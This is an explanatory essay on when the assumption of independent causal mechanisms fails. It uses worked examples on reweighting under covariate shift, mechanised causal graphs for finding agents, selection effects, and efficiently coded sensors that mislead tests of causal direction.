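# When the inputs and the mechanism change together: violations of mechanism independence under feedback, selection and adaptive agents

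## What independent mechanisms are and why robustness claims use them

A causal model describes a system as a set of variables, each determined by its direct causes and random noise. The rule that produces a variable from its direct causes is its *mechanism*. When X causes Y, the mechanism for Y is the conditional distribution P(Y|X), which gives the probability of each value of Y for every value of X. The *input distribution*, P(X), describes how often each value of X occurs. X usually has causes outside the model, and P(X) summarizes the process by which they produce X, so it also counts as a mechanism.

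People who apply causal models in machine learning commonly assume *mechanism independence*, meaning that a system's mechanisms, such as P(X) and P(Y|X), neither influence nor carry information about one another. Estimates of how a model will perform in a new setting often rest on this assumption. Suppose a hospital trains a model to predict complications, and someone uses its records to estimate the model's error at a second hospital with older patients. The estimate is good if the hospitals differ only in which patients they admit. It goes wrong if the older intake has also changed how the second hospital treats people, because the outcome for a given patient has then changed too. Mechanisms are *linked* when independence fails, so that a change in one causes or reveals a change in another. Links occur in evolved organisms, thermostats, lending and traffic forecasts, and among learning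 algorithms that share an environment.

### Altitude and temperature

The standard illustration comes from a textbook by Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf (2017), *Elements of Causal Inference*. Take the cities of some country and record the altitude A and the average annual temperature T of each. The joint distribution factorises in two ways:

P(A,T) = P(A) · P(T|A) = P(T) · P(A|T)

Both splits are mathematically correct, as they are for any joint distribution. To find the one that follows the causal direction, Peters and colleagues imagine two interventions. Raising the ground under a city would lower its temperature, but building a massive heating system around the city would not change its altitude. So altitude causes temperature, and P(T|A) is the mechanism.

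The Austrians and the Swiss may have founded their cities in different sorts of places, in which case P(A) differs between the countries. The physics that makes high places cold is the same in both, so P(T|A) carries over. In the other split, P(T) and P(A|T) can both change, as some invented figures show. Suppose that in both countries a high city is cold with probability 0.9 and a low city with probability 0.2. Where half the cities are high, 55% of cities are cold, and 82% of the cold ones are high. Where only one city in ten is high, 27% are cold, and a third of those are high. P(A|T) has dropped from 0.82 to 0.33, although P(T|A) is the same.

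With more than two variables, the causal split is the product of each variable's distribution given its direct causes. For this general case, Peters and colleagues state their principle of independent mechanisms, which is that the process that generates the variables consists of "autonomous modules that do not inform or influence each other". They call the altitude setting idealised and expect that one could construct counterexamples.

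### Influence and information

"Independence" here describes the mechanisms, while the variables themselves are normally dependent. Altitude and temperature, for example, correlate strongly because a mechanism links them. *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026) notes that this notion is broader than independence in probability theory. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) divides the principle into two senses, called "influence" and "information".

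In the influence sense, changing one mechanism leaves the others as they were. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives an example in which a child puts a ball on a sloping track at position X, and light barriers further along measure its speed Y. An older child tends to start the ball higher up, which changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Moving the barriers to a point where the ball has already lost some speed changes P(Y|X) but not P(X). Each of these changes takes one action. To change P(Y) while keeping P(X|Y) fixed, someone would have to change both the child's habits and the position of the barriers, and match the two changes to each other.

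In the information sense, mechanisms are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about another. For example, you cannot work out how fast air cools with height from a complete list of city altitudes without temperature measurements. Peters and colleagues point out that this sense applies even to a single data set in which no mechanism has ever changed, where the influence sense has no changes to describe. When mechanisms do change, the two senses overlap, because if the mechanisms change independently, the change in one gives no information about the change in another.

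Semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled inputs to a labelled training set, offers a way to test the information sense. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) argues that the extra inputs do not help when the input causes the output, because they only improve the estimate of P(X), and P(X) contains no information about P(Y|X). They may help when the input is the effect, as with handwritten digits, where a writer's intention to write a 7 causes the image that a classifier reads. The paper's evidence, a meta-analysis of results from three other studies, agreed with this prediction. This is moderate support for the information sense in the problems those studies covered.

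Mechanisms can be independent in one sense but not the other. Lange and Kording (2025), in *Causality in the human niche*, observe that everyday objects come in types with similar causal properties, so people who know about cups readily generalise to bowls. People can therefore learn about one mechanism from another, even though redesigning cups does not change bowls. The influence sense usually matters more for robustness, because the concern is that changing one factor will change the other. The information sense matters when somebody has to judge, from the inputs alone, whether the outcome rule is likely to have changed.

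Recent papers often formalize the principle by treating mechanisms as random draws across several environments, such as hospitals or countries. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) uses parameters α for how people receive a treatment and β for how the outcome responds. Each environment draws its own pair, and the assumption is that P(α,β) = P(α)P(β). In *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026), each mechanism has its own probability, from 0 to 1 inclusive, of changing in a new environment, and whether one mechanism changes is independent of whether another does. Some mechanisms can therefore be much more stable than others without violating independence.

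### Covariate shift and reweighting

*Covariate shift* is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same. Under covariate shift, an engineer can calculate a model's new error without collecting new labels.

A fixed predictor's error rate on cases with X = x, written e(x), depends only on the predictor and P(Y|X). Its total error is the sum of P(x)·e(x) over all values of x. If the input distribution changes to P′(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, every e(x) also stays the same, and the total error becomes the sum of P′(x)·e(x). In practice, engineers estimate the new total by weighting the error on each old test case by P′(x)/P(x) and averaging.

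Suppose X is 1 for patients over seventy and 0 for everyone else, and the predictor errs on 2% of the cases with X = 0 and 20% of the cases with X = 1. In a test set of 1,000 patients, 100 of them over seventy, it makes 18 errors on the younger group and 20 on the older one, an error rate of 3.8%. At the new hospital half the patients are over seventy, so each older case gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each younger case a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted errors are 100 for the older group and 10 for the younger one, which gives an error rate of 110 in 1,000, or 11%.

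The calculation also yields a *robustness claim*, a statement that a system's error or regret (its shortfall from the best achievable result) stays within a bound over a stated set of changes. If P(Y|X) is fixed, the predictor's error never exceeds 20%, however the patients' ages change, because any mixture of groups with 2% and 20% error has at most 20% error.

If the new hospital responds to its older intake by changing how it treats people over seventy, and this doubles the predictor's error on them to 40%, the total error is 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 40% = 21%.

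| Situation | Share with X = 1 | Error at X = 0 | Error at X = 1 | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.1 | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Only the input distribution moves | 0.5 | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Both factors move | 0.5 | 2% | 40% | 21% |

Reweighting would still have given 11%, because the old records contain no data on the new treatment. The error now exceeds 20%, the apparent maximum over every possible mix of patients. Bounding the error when both P(X) and P(Y|X) change requires a further assumption about how much P(Y|X) can change.

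Mechanism independence supports the premise that P(Y|X) stays fixed less strongly than some statements of it suggest. *Causal Inference* (2025) describes the two-variable case as invariance: the mechanism from X to Y does not vary with the distribution of X. That rules out a change in P(Y|X) that happens because P(X) changed, but not a separate change that happens at the same time. Peters and colleagues argue that a shift in P(X) gives no information about whether P(Y|X) has also shifted, so one keeps using the old P(Y|X) for lack of a better candidate. Janzing and Garrido Mejia likewise treat covariate shift as a reasonable assumption only while there is no further evidence. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen add a stronger hypothesis, that small changes in a distribution usually affect only some of the mechanisms. If that is right, P(Y|X) is likely to stay fixed when the overall change is small.

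In the hospital example, suppose the treatment of older patients has a 10% chance of changing at any new hospital, and that the change always doubles the error on them. At a new hospital with many older patients, the overall error is 11% if the treatment stays the same and 21% if it changes. Under independence, knowing that the hospital has many older patients doesn't affect the 10% chance of a change, so the expected error is 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 21% = 12%. If an older intake always comes with the new treatment, the expected error is 21%. The average rate of change across all hospitals can be 10% in both cases.

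Reweighting has limits even when P(Y|X) is fixed. It needs the old and new inputs to overlap, as *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) notes. If the first hospital had never seen a patient over seventy, there would be no errors in that age group to weight. When the overlap is thin, the estimate is imprecise. In the example, the 11% rests almost entirely on 20 errors among 100 older patients, and its standard error is about 2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for the original 3.8%. A fixed P(Y|X) also does not make the old predictor the right one to keep. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where the old inputs were common and badly where the new inputs are common.

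X also has to be the cause. When a classifier predicts a cause from its effect, as with the digits, the stable factor is P(X|Y). If people write the digits in different proportions, P(X) and P(Y|X) both change, just as P(A|T) changed with a different spread of altitudes.

### Autonomy in econometrics

The idea is much older than machine learning. Economists in the 1930s and 1940s wanted to know which of their equations would still hold after a change in policy, and they called this property "autonomy". Peters and colleagues trace it through Ragnar Frisch, who with Frederick Waugh connected structural relations with invariance in 1933, and Trygve Haavelmo, who in 1943 read structural equations as statements about hypothetical controlled experiments. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) states that Haavelmo already assumed that changing one structural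 equation leaves the others unchanged, which is the influence sense almost word for word. The paper also draws on John Aldrich's 1989 history of autonomy, in which the most basic question about any relation is "How autonomous is it?"

Autonomy is a matter of degree, which the modern principle tends to hide by treating modules as simply autonomous. Leonid Hurwicz made this explicit in 1962. As Peters and colleagues report his view, a system of equations is structural if it is invariant over some domain of modifications. A relation could then be structural for changes in the tax rate but not for a change of currency. Similarly, a robustness claim has no definite content until someone lists the changes it covers.

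### The exception for design and evolution

Peters and colleagues state the principle and immediately add that some systems will not satisfy it, such as those whose mechanisms "have been tuned to each other by design or evolution". The principle is plausible for a mechanism that works the same way whatever its input. Atmospheric physics is an example, because no process adjusted how air cools with height to suit the locations of Austrian towns. But natural selection did adjust eyes to the light that reaches them, and engineers choose a thermostat's settings with the local weather in mind. An ordinary causal graph cannot represent this kind of link between a mechanism and its inputs without an extra node for each mechanism.

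The assumption can also fail without tuning. Schölkopf and colleagues mention earlier work by Amos Storkey on data sets in which both factors differ, for instance because cases were selected according to a common effect of X and Y. In that case the physical process may be unchanged, and the link between the factors comes from how the data were collected.

An evolutionary origin does not always spoil a prediction either. The same 2012 paper uses an evolved mechanism as its example of *independence*: splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin RNA. It assumes that the basic splicing mechanism is stable across species whose genomic sequences have different statistics, so a causal model of splicing might transfer from one species to another. Both positions can be right if the time scales differ. A mechanism shaped by ancient inputs can stay fixed while today's inputs vary. Independence in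 the influence sense then holds over the period of interest, even though the mechanism still carries information about the inputs that shaped it.

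## How one mechanism comes to depend on another

An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect, but no node for a rule, such as how a hospital treats its older patients. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) add nodes for the rules. They wanted to work out from experiments which parts of a system are agents, but their graphs can also represent a failure of mechanism independence exactly.

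### Mechanised graphs

A *mechanised causal graph* contains the ordinary variables, such as altitude and temperature, which Kenton and colleagues call *object-level variables*. For each of these, it also has a *mechanism variable* that specifies how the object-level variable depends on its direct causes. The mechanised version of the graph X → Y adds M_X, which stands for P(X) and has an arrow into X, and M_Y, which stands for P(Y|X) and has an arrow into Y.

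An arrow between two mechanism variables is a *mechanism edge*. The edge M_X → M_Y means that at least some changes to the input distribution would change the outcome rule, with everything else held fixed. A graph without mechanism edges satisfies independence in the influence sense. Mechanism edges can form loops, unlike object-level arrows.

Kenton and colleagues credit Philip Dawid with a 2002 version of graphs that have a parameter node for each variable. Dawid acknowledged that the parameters might be linked but did not study the links. The version with edges between mechanisms comes from game theory. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) uses these edges to show that one player's strategy depends on another's.

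A mechanism edge is shorthand for ordinary causation spread over time. Kenton and colleagues show this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a reward. The reward rule affects the reward in round one, which the algorithm uses to set its rule for picking an option in round two. If a modeller leaves out the events of round one, the graph has an arrow from the reward rule to round two's picking rule. Merging the two rounds' copies of each rule then gives a graph with one mechanism edge, from the reward rule to the picking rule.

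### A mouse on ice

The main example in *Discovering Agents* is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right (D), but the floor is icy, so its final position (X) matches its choice only with probability p = 0.75. Otherwise it slides the other way. The cheese is in the right square with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The mouse gets a utility (U) of 1 if it finds the cheese and 0 otherwise.

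If the mouse heads right, it finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. Repeating this calculation with other values of p and q shows when the best choice changes.

| p | q | Chance of cheese, heading right | Chance of cheese, heading left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Right |
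| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |

The parameter p belongs to M_X and q belongs to M_U. When q falls to 0.1 and the mouse knows it, the mouse switches to the left, so the graph has an edge M_U → M_D. Changing p can also make the mouse switch, which gives the edge M_X → M_D. Lowering q to 0.6 does not change the mouse's choice, so an experimenter who tried only that value would miss the edge M_U → M_D. No edge leaves M_D, because the mouse's habits do not affect the cheese or the ice.

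In a further experiment, the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, and the mouse stops responding to how slippery the ice is, so position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. In another, the mouse's choice no longer affects its position, and it stops responding to the cheese parameter as well. Kenton and colleagues conclude from such tests that D is a decision and U is its goal.

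### Interventions before and after the policy

A *policy* is the rule by which an agent picks an action given what it observes. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before the agents choose their policies, which the agents can take into account, from interventions made afterwards. In a mechanised graph, the first kind amounts to changing a mechanism variable, and the second to changing an object-level variable while the policies stay the same.

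Moving the cheese after the mouse has settled on going right cuts the mouse's success rate from 70% to 30%. If the cheese moves first and the mouse knows, it goes left and still succeeds 70% of the time. Kenton and colleagues suggest imagining that someone puts the mouse in the same corridor repeatedly and that it learns only from earlier trials. The mouse can adapt if the change applies to every trial, but not if it applies to one trial after the mouse has finished learning. The effect of the same physical change therefore depends on when it happens and how long it lasts.

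With several agents, some may know about a change and others may not. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) extends the distinction to this case by letting each agent respond only to the interventions it can see. For example, one shop might set its prices knowing about a new tax, while its competitor finds out only after setting its own.

### What counts as an agent

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly blocks the water well, but it would be the same rock if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent. They contrast this with an earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, under which a system is an agent if a goal describes its behaviour compactly. That definition depends only on what a system actually does, so it could count the rock as an agent.

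A thermostat fails the test too. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room got cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the replacement, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent.

The same applies to reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from rewards. After training, the policy is usually *frozen*, meaning it no longer changes, so it does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Training would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so Kenton and colleagues count the policy and its training together as an agent.

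Mechanism edges depend on the time scale in the same way. An edge runs from the environment to the policy over a period that includes training, but not over a period after training has ended.

### Where agents break independence

Kenton and colleagues show that a variable's mechanism violates the independence principle if it is an agent's decision rule, or if it is *strategically relevant* to one, meaning that changing it can change which decision rule is best.

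Changing q in the cheese mechanism changes the mouse's policy, which violates independence in the influence sense. Changing the policy does not change q, but the policy does give information about q, which violates independence in the information sense. Someone who knows that p is 0.75 and sees the mouse choose the right can infer that q is at least 0.5.

Not every mechanism around an agent is strategically relevant to it. Under a test that Kenton and colleagues take from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, a mechanism is relevant if learning that it had changed could give the agent more information about its utility, given its action and everything it observes when it acts. For example, a doctor may know each patient's age before choosing a treatment. If more older patients arrive, the best treatment for a particular seventy-five-year-old stays the same, provided that patients do not compete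 for time or beds. The age distribution is therefore irrelevant to the doctor's rule for choosing treatments.

The age mix of a hospital's patients can affect decisions that the hospital makes before it sees them. Suppose a specialist team prevents a complication in one in ten patients over seventy, and the hospital hires the team only if it would prevent more than 20 complications per thousand patients. If 100 patients per thousand are over seventy, the team would prevent 10 complications, so the hospital does not hire it. If 500 are over seventy, the team would prevent 50, so the hospital hires it. The risk for a patient over seventy therefore depends on how many other patients are over seventy, and P(Y|X) changes with P(X).

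Kenton and colleagues say that their result limits the principle to systems whose data come from a process without agents, and they name sociological data as a likely problem. The result doesn't require a limit that broad. In the mouse's world, the mechanisms for the ice and the cheese remain independent of each other, so a claim that relies only on those two still holds.

### The recommender that learns from users' reactions

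Some researchers worry that content recommenders push people towards extreme views because people with such views click more predictably. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed training the recommender on *predicted* clicks instead of actual ones, using a model of the user's initial opinion. The ordinary causal graph of this design has no arrow from the user's later opinion to the predicted clicks. The recommender therefore seems to gain nothing by changing what people think, and Everitt and colleagues judged the design safe on that point.

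*Discovering Agents*, which Everitt also co-wrote, challenges that conclusion. The answer depends on where the click predictions come from. If engineers train the click model on records of past users, as is common, then the way users react to content shapes the model, and the model shapes the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph has this path:

how opinions react to content → how the model predicts clicks → what the recommender shows

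Suppose 35% of users click on a mild video. A provocative video wins some people over, and 80% of those people click on it, compared with 20% of everyone else. If it wins over 40% of users, the click rate in past records is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, and the recommender chooses the provocative video. If it wins over only 10%, the rate is 26%, and the recommender chooses the mild one. The policy depends on how easily the content sways people, even though the calculation for any particular user doesn't include anyone's later opinion.

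If the click predictions came from a procedure that did not learn from such reactions, the first arrow would disappear. Both designs have the same ordinary graph, so we cannot tell from that graph whether the recommender is safe. Kenton and colleagues conclude that analyzing incentives from an ordinary graph is reliable only when every mechanism edge points into a decision. They did not measure a real recommender, so the strength of the path in practice still has to be measured.

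### Assumptions and failures

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right agents under five assumptions. Agents must choose optimally in every situation, including after any change the experimenter makes. They must break ties in a consistent order, so that they don't switch rules without a reason. The experimenter must be able to set any mechanism to any deterministic function and let the agents know. Only decisions may respond to other mechanisms for the sake of a later goal. Each connected group of decisions and goals must belong to a single agent.

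An experimenter can come close to these conditions in a software simulation, but not in a hospital or a market. Outside simulations, the method is mostly a disciplined thought experiment. It can find decisions without the full set of assumptions, but it may then also mislabel other things as decisions.

Kenton and colleagues give two cases in which the last assumption fails. In one, a robot and a human have the same goal, but the robot has to infer the human's preferences in order to help. The method attributes all their decisions to a single agent. In the other, one agent's choice affects a second agent's utility but not its own, and the method does not identify the first agent as an agent. The first agent's policy may still affect its own utility by changing how the second agent behaves, but the optimality assumptions rule out such planning. Kenton and colleagues believe that the mechanism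 edges are correct in both cases, and that the errors arise in translating the edges into agents and goals. These failures matter less to someone who only wants to know which mechanisms are linked.

Where a mechanism edge points can depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues consider the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. If all three are in the model, the blueprint is a decision, and a change in the temperature scale would change how the designer draws it. If the modeller leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and the mechanism edge points to it instead.

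The same thing happens at the hospital. In a model that includes the specialist team, the number of older patients affects the hiring rule, but a patient's risk given both age and whether the team is present stays the same. A model that omits the team has an edge directly from P(X) to P(Y|X). Adding the right variable can turn a link that makes reweighting fail into one that an engineer can account for.

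### Groups of independent mechanisms

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) examine whether a group of parts could behave like an agent as a whole when none of the parts adapts to anything. They compare a detailed model of the parts with a coarse model that treats the group as one unit. The coarse model is acceptable if it gives the same predictions as the detailed one under matching interventions, and if every intervention in the coarse model matches at least one in the detailed model.

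They prove that the group cannot be an agent that changes its policy with its circumstances if every mechanism in it stays the same whatever the mechanisms outside it do. Any two sets of circumstances in the coarse model have matching interventions in the detailed one. The parts respond to their inputs in the same way under both interventions, because their mechanisms never change. Since the two models agree, the group's policy must be the same in both sets of circumstances.

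The proof also requires that the coarse model keep distinct inputs separate. Suppose a part outputs yes for 20% of type A cases and 80% of type B cases, and the coarse model merges the two types. With equal numbers of each, the part outputs yes for 50% of cases. If 90% are type A, it outputs yes for 26%, so in the coarse model the part seems to have adapted even though it has not changed.

Agents whose choices depend on each other do not always form a single larger agent. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents who both receive 1 if they both pick option 0, 2 if they both pick option 1, and nothing if they differ. Each picks its best response to the other's choice, so they can get stuck on option 0, where neither gains by switching alone. A single agent choosing for both would always pick option 1, so the pair does not count as a single agent. It would if each agent chose on the assumption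 that the other would respond to its choice.

Some linked parts together form an agent. In an actor-critic learner, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic learns to predict the reward for each action and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction. The critic's only objective is accuracy, and the actor's only objective is a high score from the critic. Kenton and colleagues suggested that the pair could be modelled as one agent that seeks reward, and Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this works exactly in a single-step problem.

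They also tested the idea on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens, who vote on how much their country may pollute. After changing the citizens' preferences, they predicted the new pollution levels with a model that treats each country as an agent. The baseline predicted no change.

| Voting system | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
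| Citizens report preferences, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| One citizen chosen at random decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The result for honest reporting was expected because the country-level model is mathematically exact in that case. The median vote is a more informative test because the model was not guaranteed to fit. Both results come from one invented population, and Jørgensen and colleagues present them as a proof of concept. Their framework describes agents that have reached an equilibrium, so it does not cover agents that are still learning and whose behaviour may cycle.

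### Five routes to a link

Agents can link mechanisms, but links can also arise without a decision. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two variables are statistically dependent, one causes the other or they have a common cause. *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (2008) extends this from variables to single objects, such as the genomes of two species. If two objects share significantly more information than chance would explain, one influenced the other or something else influenced both. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, add selection, where the dependence comes from how cases entered the data. Applying these explanations to mechanisms, and allowing influence in both directions, gives five ways one mechanism can come to depend on another.

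| Route | Example | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs shape the mechanism | An engineer designs a camera for the light where people will use it | input distribution → mechanism |
| The mechanism shapes the inputs | A bank changes its lending rule, and different people apply | mechanism → input distribution |
| Both at once | A traffic app changes where people drive, then retrains on the new traffic | input distribution ⇄ mechanism |
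| A common designer | A school writes both the exam questions and the marking scheme | input distribution ← designer → mechanism |
| Conditioning on a common effect | A garage sees only cars that would not start | input → selection ← outcome |

When two mechanisms depend on each other, more than one combination of them may be consistent. Jørgensen and colleagues use the textbook case of two people who want to spend an evening together, although one prefers the opera and the other football. Each person's policy depends on the other's. The two policies are consistent if both people choose the opera, both choose football, or each picks their own favourite with probability two thirds. Someone who knew all their preferences could not tell which of the three would happen.

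Poorly chosen variables can also create the appearance of a link. Jørgensen and colleagues imagine one agent who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another who wants as few as possible. If a modeller gives each agent's satisfaction its own node, no causal process connects the two nodes, but they depend on each other by definition because both measure the number of bicycles.

Chen and colleagues give the example of a garage that sees only cars that won't start. A car starts if its battery has charge and its starter works. Suppose one car in ten has a flat battery and, independently, one in ten has a broken starter. Then 19% of cars fail to start, and 10/19, or 53%, of the cars at the garage have a broken starter. If cold weather raises the share of flat batteries to 30%, then 37% of cars fail to start, and only 10/37, or 27%, of those at the garage have a broken starter. The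 weather roughly halves the share of broken starters in the garage's records without affecting the starters themselves.

Chen and colleagues show how to replace a model that includes the hidden selection with an ordinary model of the selected cars, in which the battery and the starter are dependent. A mechanic can use the new model to predict the effect of a repair without knowing how the cars were selected. Charging the battery would start 47% of the cars at the garage before the cold weather and 73% during it.

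The cars pass through the garage's filter once. In a population that reproduces, the survivors of one round of selection produce the generation that goes through the next. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (2026) argues that this repeated selection creates further dependencies, which a model with a single filter misses.

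## Evolved and engineered mechanisms fitted to their inputs

Repeated selection can also shape a mechanism to suit its inputs, as it shaped eyes to suit the light that reaches them. Engineers can produce the same dependence much faster. A *fitted mechanism* is one shaped partly by the distribution of its inputs. In a mechanised graph, fitting appears as an edge from M_X to M_Y.

Efficient coding is a precise theory in neuroscience of how neurons are fitted to their inputs. *Bayesian efficient coding* (Park and Pillow, 2026) traces the theory to Fred Attneave and Horace Barlow, who proposed that sensory neurons transmit as much information about the environment as their limits allow. In a simple case, the theory predicts the exact shape of a neuron's response.

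### The best response curve for a limited range

Suppose a sensor turns an input x between 0 and 1 into an output y between 0 and 1. Its response curve f always rises with x, and it has no noise, but it can produce only K different output levels. The *mutual information* between input and output is the amount by which seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the input:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

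H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A noiseless sensor always gives the same output for the same input, so H(Y|X) is zero and the information equals H(Y). The entropy of K levels reaches its maximum, log₂K, when every level is equally common. The best curve therefore uses all the output levels equally often.

If the outputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the share of outputs at or below any value y in that range is y. Because f rises with x, the output is at or below f(x) exactly when the input is at or below x. The share of inputs at or below x is the cumulative distribution function F(x), so f(x) = F(x). The slope of f at x is therefore the input density p(x), so the sensor is most sensitive where inputs are most common.

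If p(x) = 2x, high inputs are more common than low ones, and the best curve is the cumulative distribution, f(x) = x². With four equally spaced output levels, the boundaries between them fall at inputs of 0.50, 0.71 and 0.87, so each level receives a quarter of the inputs and the sensor transmits 2 bits. A straight line, f(x) = x, would give the four levels 6%, 19%, 31% and 44% of the inputs and transmit 1.75 bits.

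### A causal test that gives the wrong direction

Some methods use mechanism independence to infer which of two variables causes the other. One of them, information-geometric causal inference, applies to noiseless relationships like this one. After scaling both variables to run from 0 to 1, it assumes that the places where the curve is steep have nothing to do with the places where inputs are common. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012) expresses this as a covariance between log f′(x) and p(x), with x spread evenly over the range:

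Cov = ∫ log f′(x) · p(x) dx − ∫ log f′(x) dx

Under independence, the covariance should be about 0. For the fitted sensor, f′(x) and p(x) are both 2x. With natural logarithms, the first integral is ln 2 − 0.5, or 0.19, and the second is ln 2 − 1, or −0.31. The covariance is the difference between them, 0.5.

The rule in *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) uses only the first integral to choose a direction, and selects X as the cause of Y if that integral is negative. If the covariance is zero, the first integral equals the second, which cannot be positive. This is because a curve that rises from 0 to 1 has an average slope of 1, and the average of the logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average, which is 0. But for the fitted sensor the first integral is +0.19, so the rule selects the output as the cause of the input.

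The reverse relationship, x = √y, also satisfies the independence condition perfectly, because the outputs are uniform and a uniform density cannot covary with anything. In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out that passing any variable through its own cumulative distribution makes it uniform, so that it automatically meets the condition. They were studying algorithms that try to recover hidden signals from mixtures, but an efficient sensor performs the same transformation physically.

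A sensor does not need to fit its inputs perfectly to mislead the test. With the same inputs, p(x) = 2x, other curves give these results:

| Response curve | Covariance | Value the rule uses | Inferred cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | −0.25 | −0.44 | Input (correct) |
| x^1.5 | 0.25 | 0.16 | Output (wrong) |
| x² (perfect fit) | 0.50 | 0.19 | Output (wrong) |
| x⁴ | 1.50 | −0.11 | Input (correct) |

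Among curves that are powers of x, the rule favors the wrong answer most strongly when the fit is perfect. The covariance is larger at x⁴, but the curve bends more than a perfect fit requires, and the rule gives the right answer.

*Justifying Information-Geometric Causal Inference* (2014) explains why the test works when independence holds. A flat part of the curve squeezes many inputs into a narrow range of outputs, so outputs pile up there and the output has irregularities beyond those of the input. In information terms, which Gresele and colleagues also set out, the input's departure from a uniform distribution (0.19 in the example) and the curve's distortion (0.31) should add up to 0.50 in the output under independence. In the fitted sensor the two cancel, and the output is uniform. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* rejects the reverse direction because it would need "mutual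 adjustments" between the input density and the mechanism, but evolution and engineering can make such adjustments.

### Whitening filters and concert halls

A *whitening filter* is an engineered example with several inputs. It rescales and combines signals so that they become uncorrelated and have equal variance, which makes them easier to analyse. Gresele and colleagues note that when separating n mixed sources, whitening reduces the number of unknowns from n² to n(n−1)/2, or from 100 to 45 for ten sources.

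Suppose two uncorrelated signals have variances 4 and 1, so their covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 1). An engineer measures them and builds the filter A = diag(0.5, 1), which halves the first signal and leaves the second unchanged. Halving a signal divides its variance by 4, so both outputs have variance 1.

For linear systems, the counterpart of the covariance condition is the *trace condition*, where τ is the average of a matrix's diagonal entries:

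τ(AΣAᵀ) = τ(Σ) · τ(AAᵀ)

Under independence, the average output variance would be 2.5 × 0.625, or about 1.56, but it is actually 1. An engineer who had not looked at the signals might just as easily have built diag(1, 0.5), which halves the weaker signal and gives output variances of 4 and 0.25, an average of 2.125. The mean of 1 and 2.125 is 1.56, so the value expected under independence is the average result of choosing blindly between the two filters. In the reverse direction, from the whitened signals to the original ones, the condition holds exactly, so this test also wrongly identifies the output as the cause.

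An optimal filter does not always leave this signature. In Park and Pillow's model of neurons with Gaussian noise, whitening maximizes information. But if the goal is to minimize the mean squared error, and the noise variances (0.4 and 0.1, for example) are proportional to the signal variances, the best filter multiplies both signals by the same number and the trace condition holds exactly. The engineer still used the signal and noise statistics to find that filter, so passing the test does not prove that the mechanism was chosen independently.

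Gresele and colleagues use the example of several people speaking at a party, and assume that the speakers' positions are not tuned to the room's acoustics or to the microphones. This is reasonable for a party but not for a concert hall, which architects design around its stage. Suppose a hall has ten zones, and a sound from the stage reaches the audience with strength 4, while the same sound from any other zone has strength 1. If musicians chose a zone at random, the average strength would be 1.3. Because they play on the stage, it is 4. Moving a choir to the balcony lowers its strength to 1, although the hall has not changed. A sound engineer could predict this from measurements of every zone, but not from the average strength at past concerts.

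### Three biological systems

In 1981, Simon Laughlin tested the cumulative-distribution prediction in the blowfly. He measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes, then recorded how the fly's large monopolar cells, which carry contrast signals in its visual system, responded to sudden increases and decreases in contrast. Their response curve closely resembled the cumulative distribution of the natural contrasts. Park and Pillow refitted ten response points read from his published graph and found that the prediction had a root-mean-square error of 0.051 on a response scale from 0 to 1.

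The data points are averages of only six cells and come from a single environment. The match fits the idea that natural scenes shaped the cells, and the reverse is hard to imagine, since a blowfly's eye does not change the contrast of the landscape. But Laughlin did not change the distribution of contrasts to test whether the cells' responses would change too.

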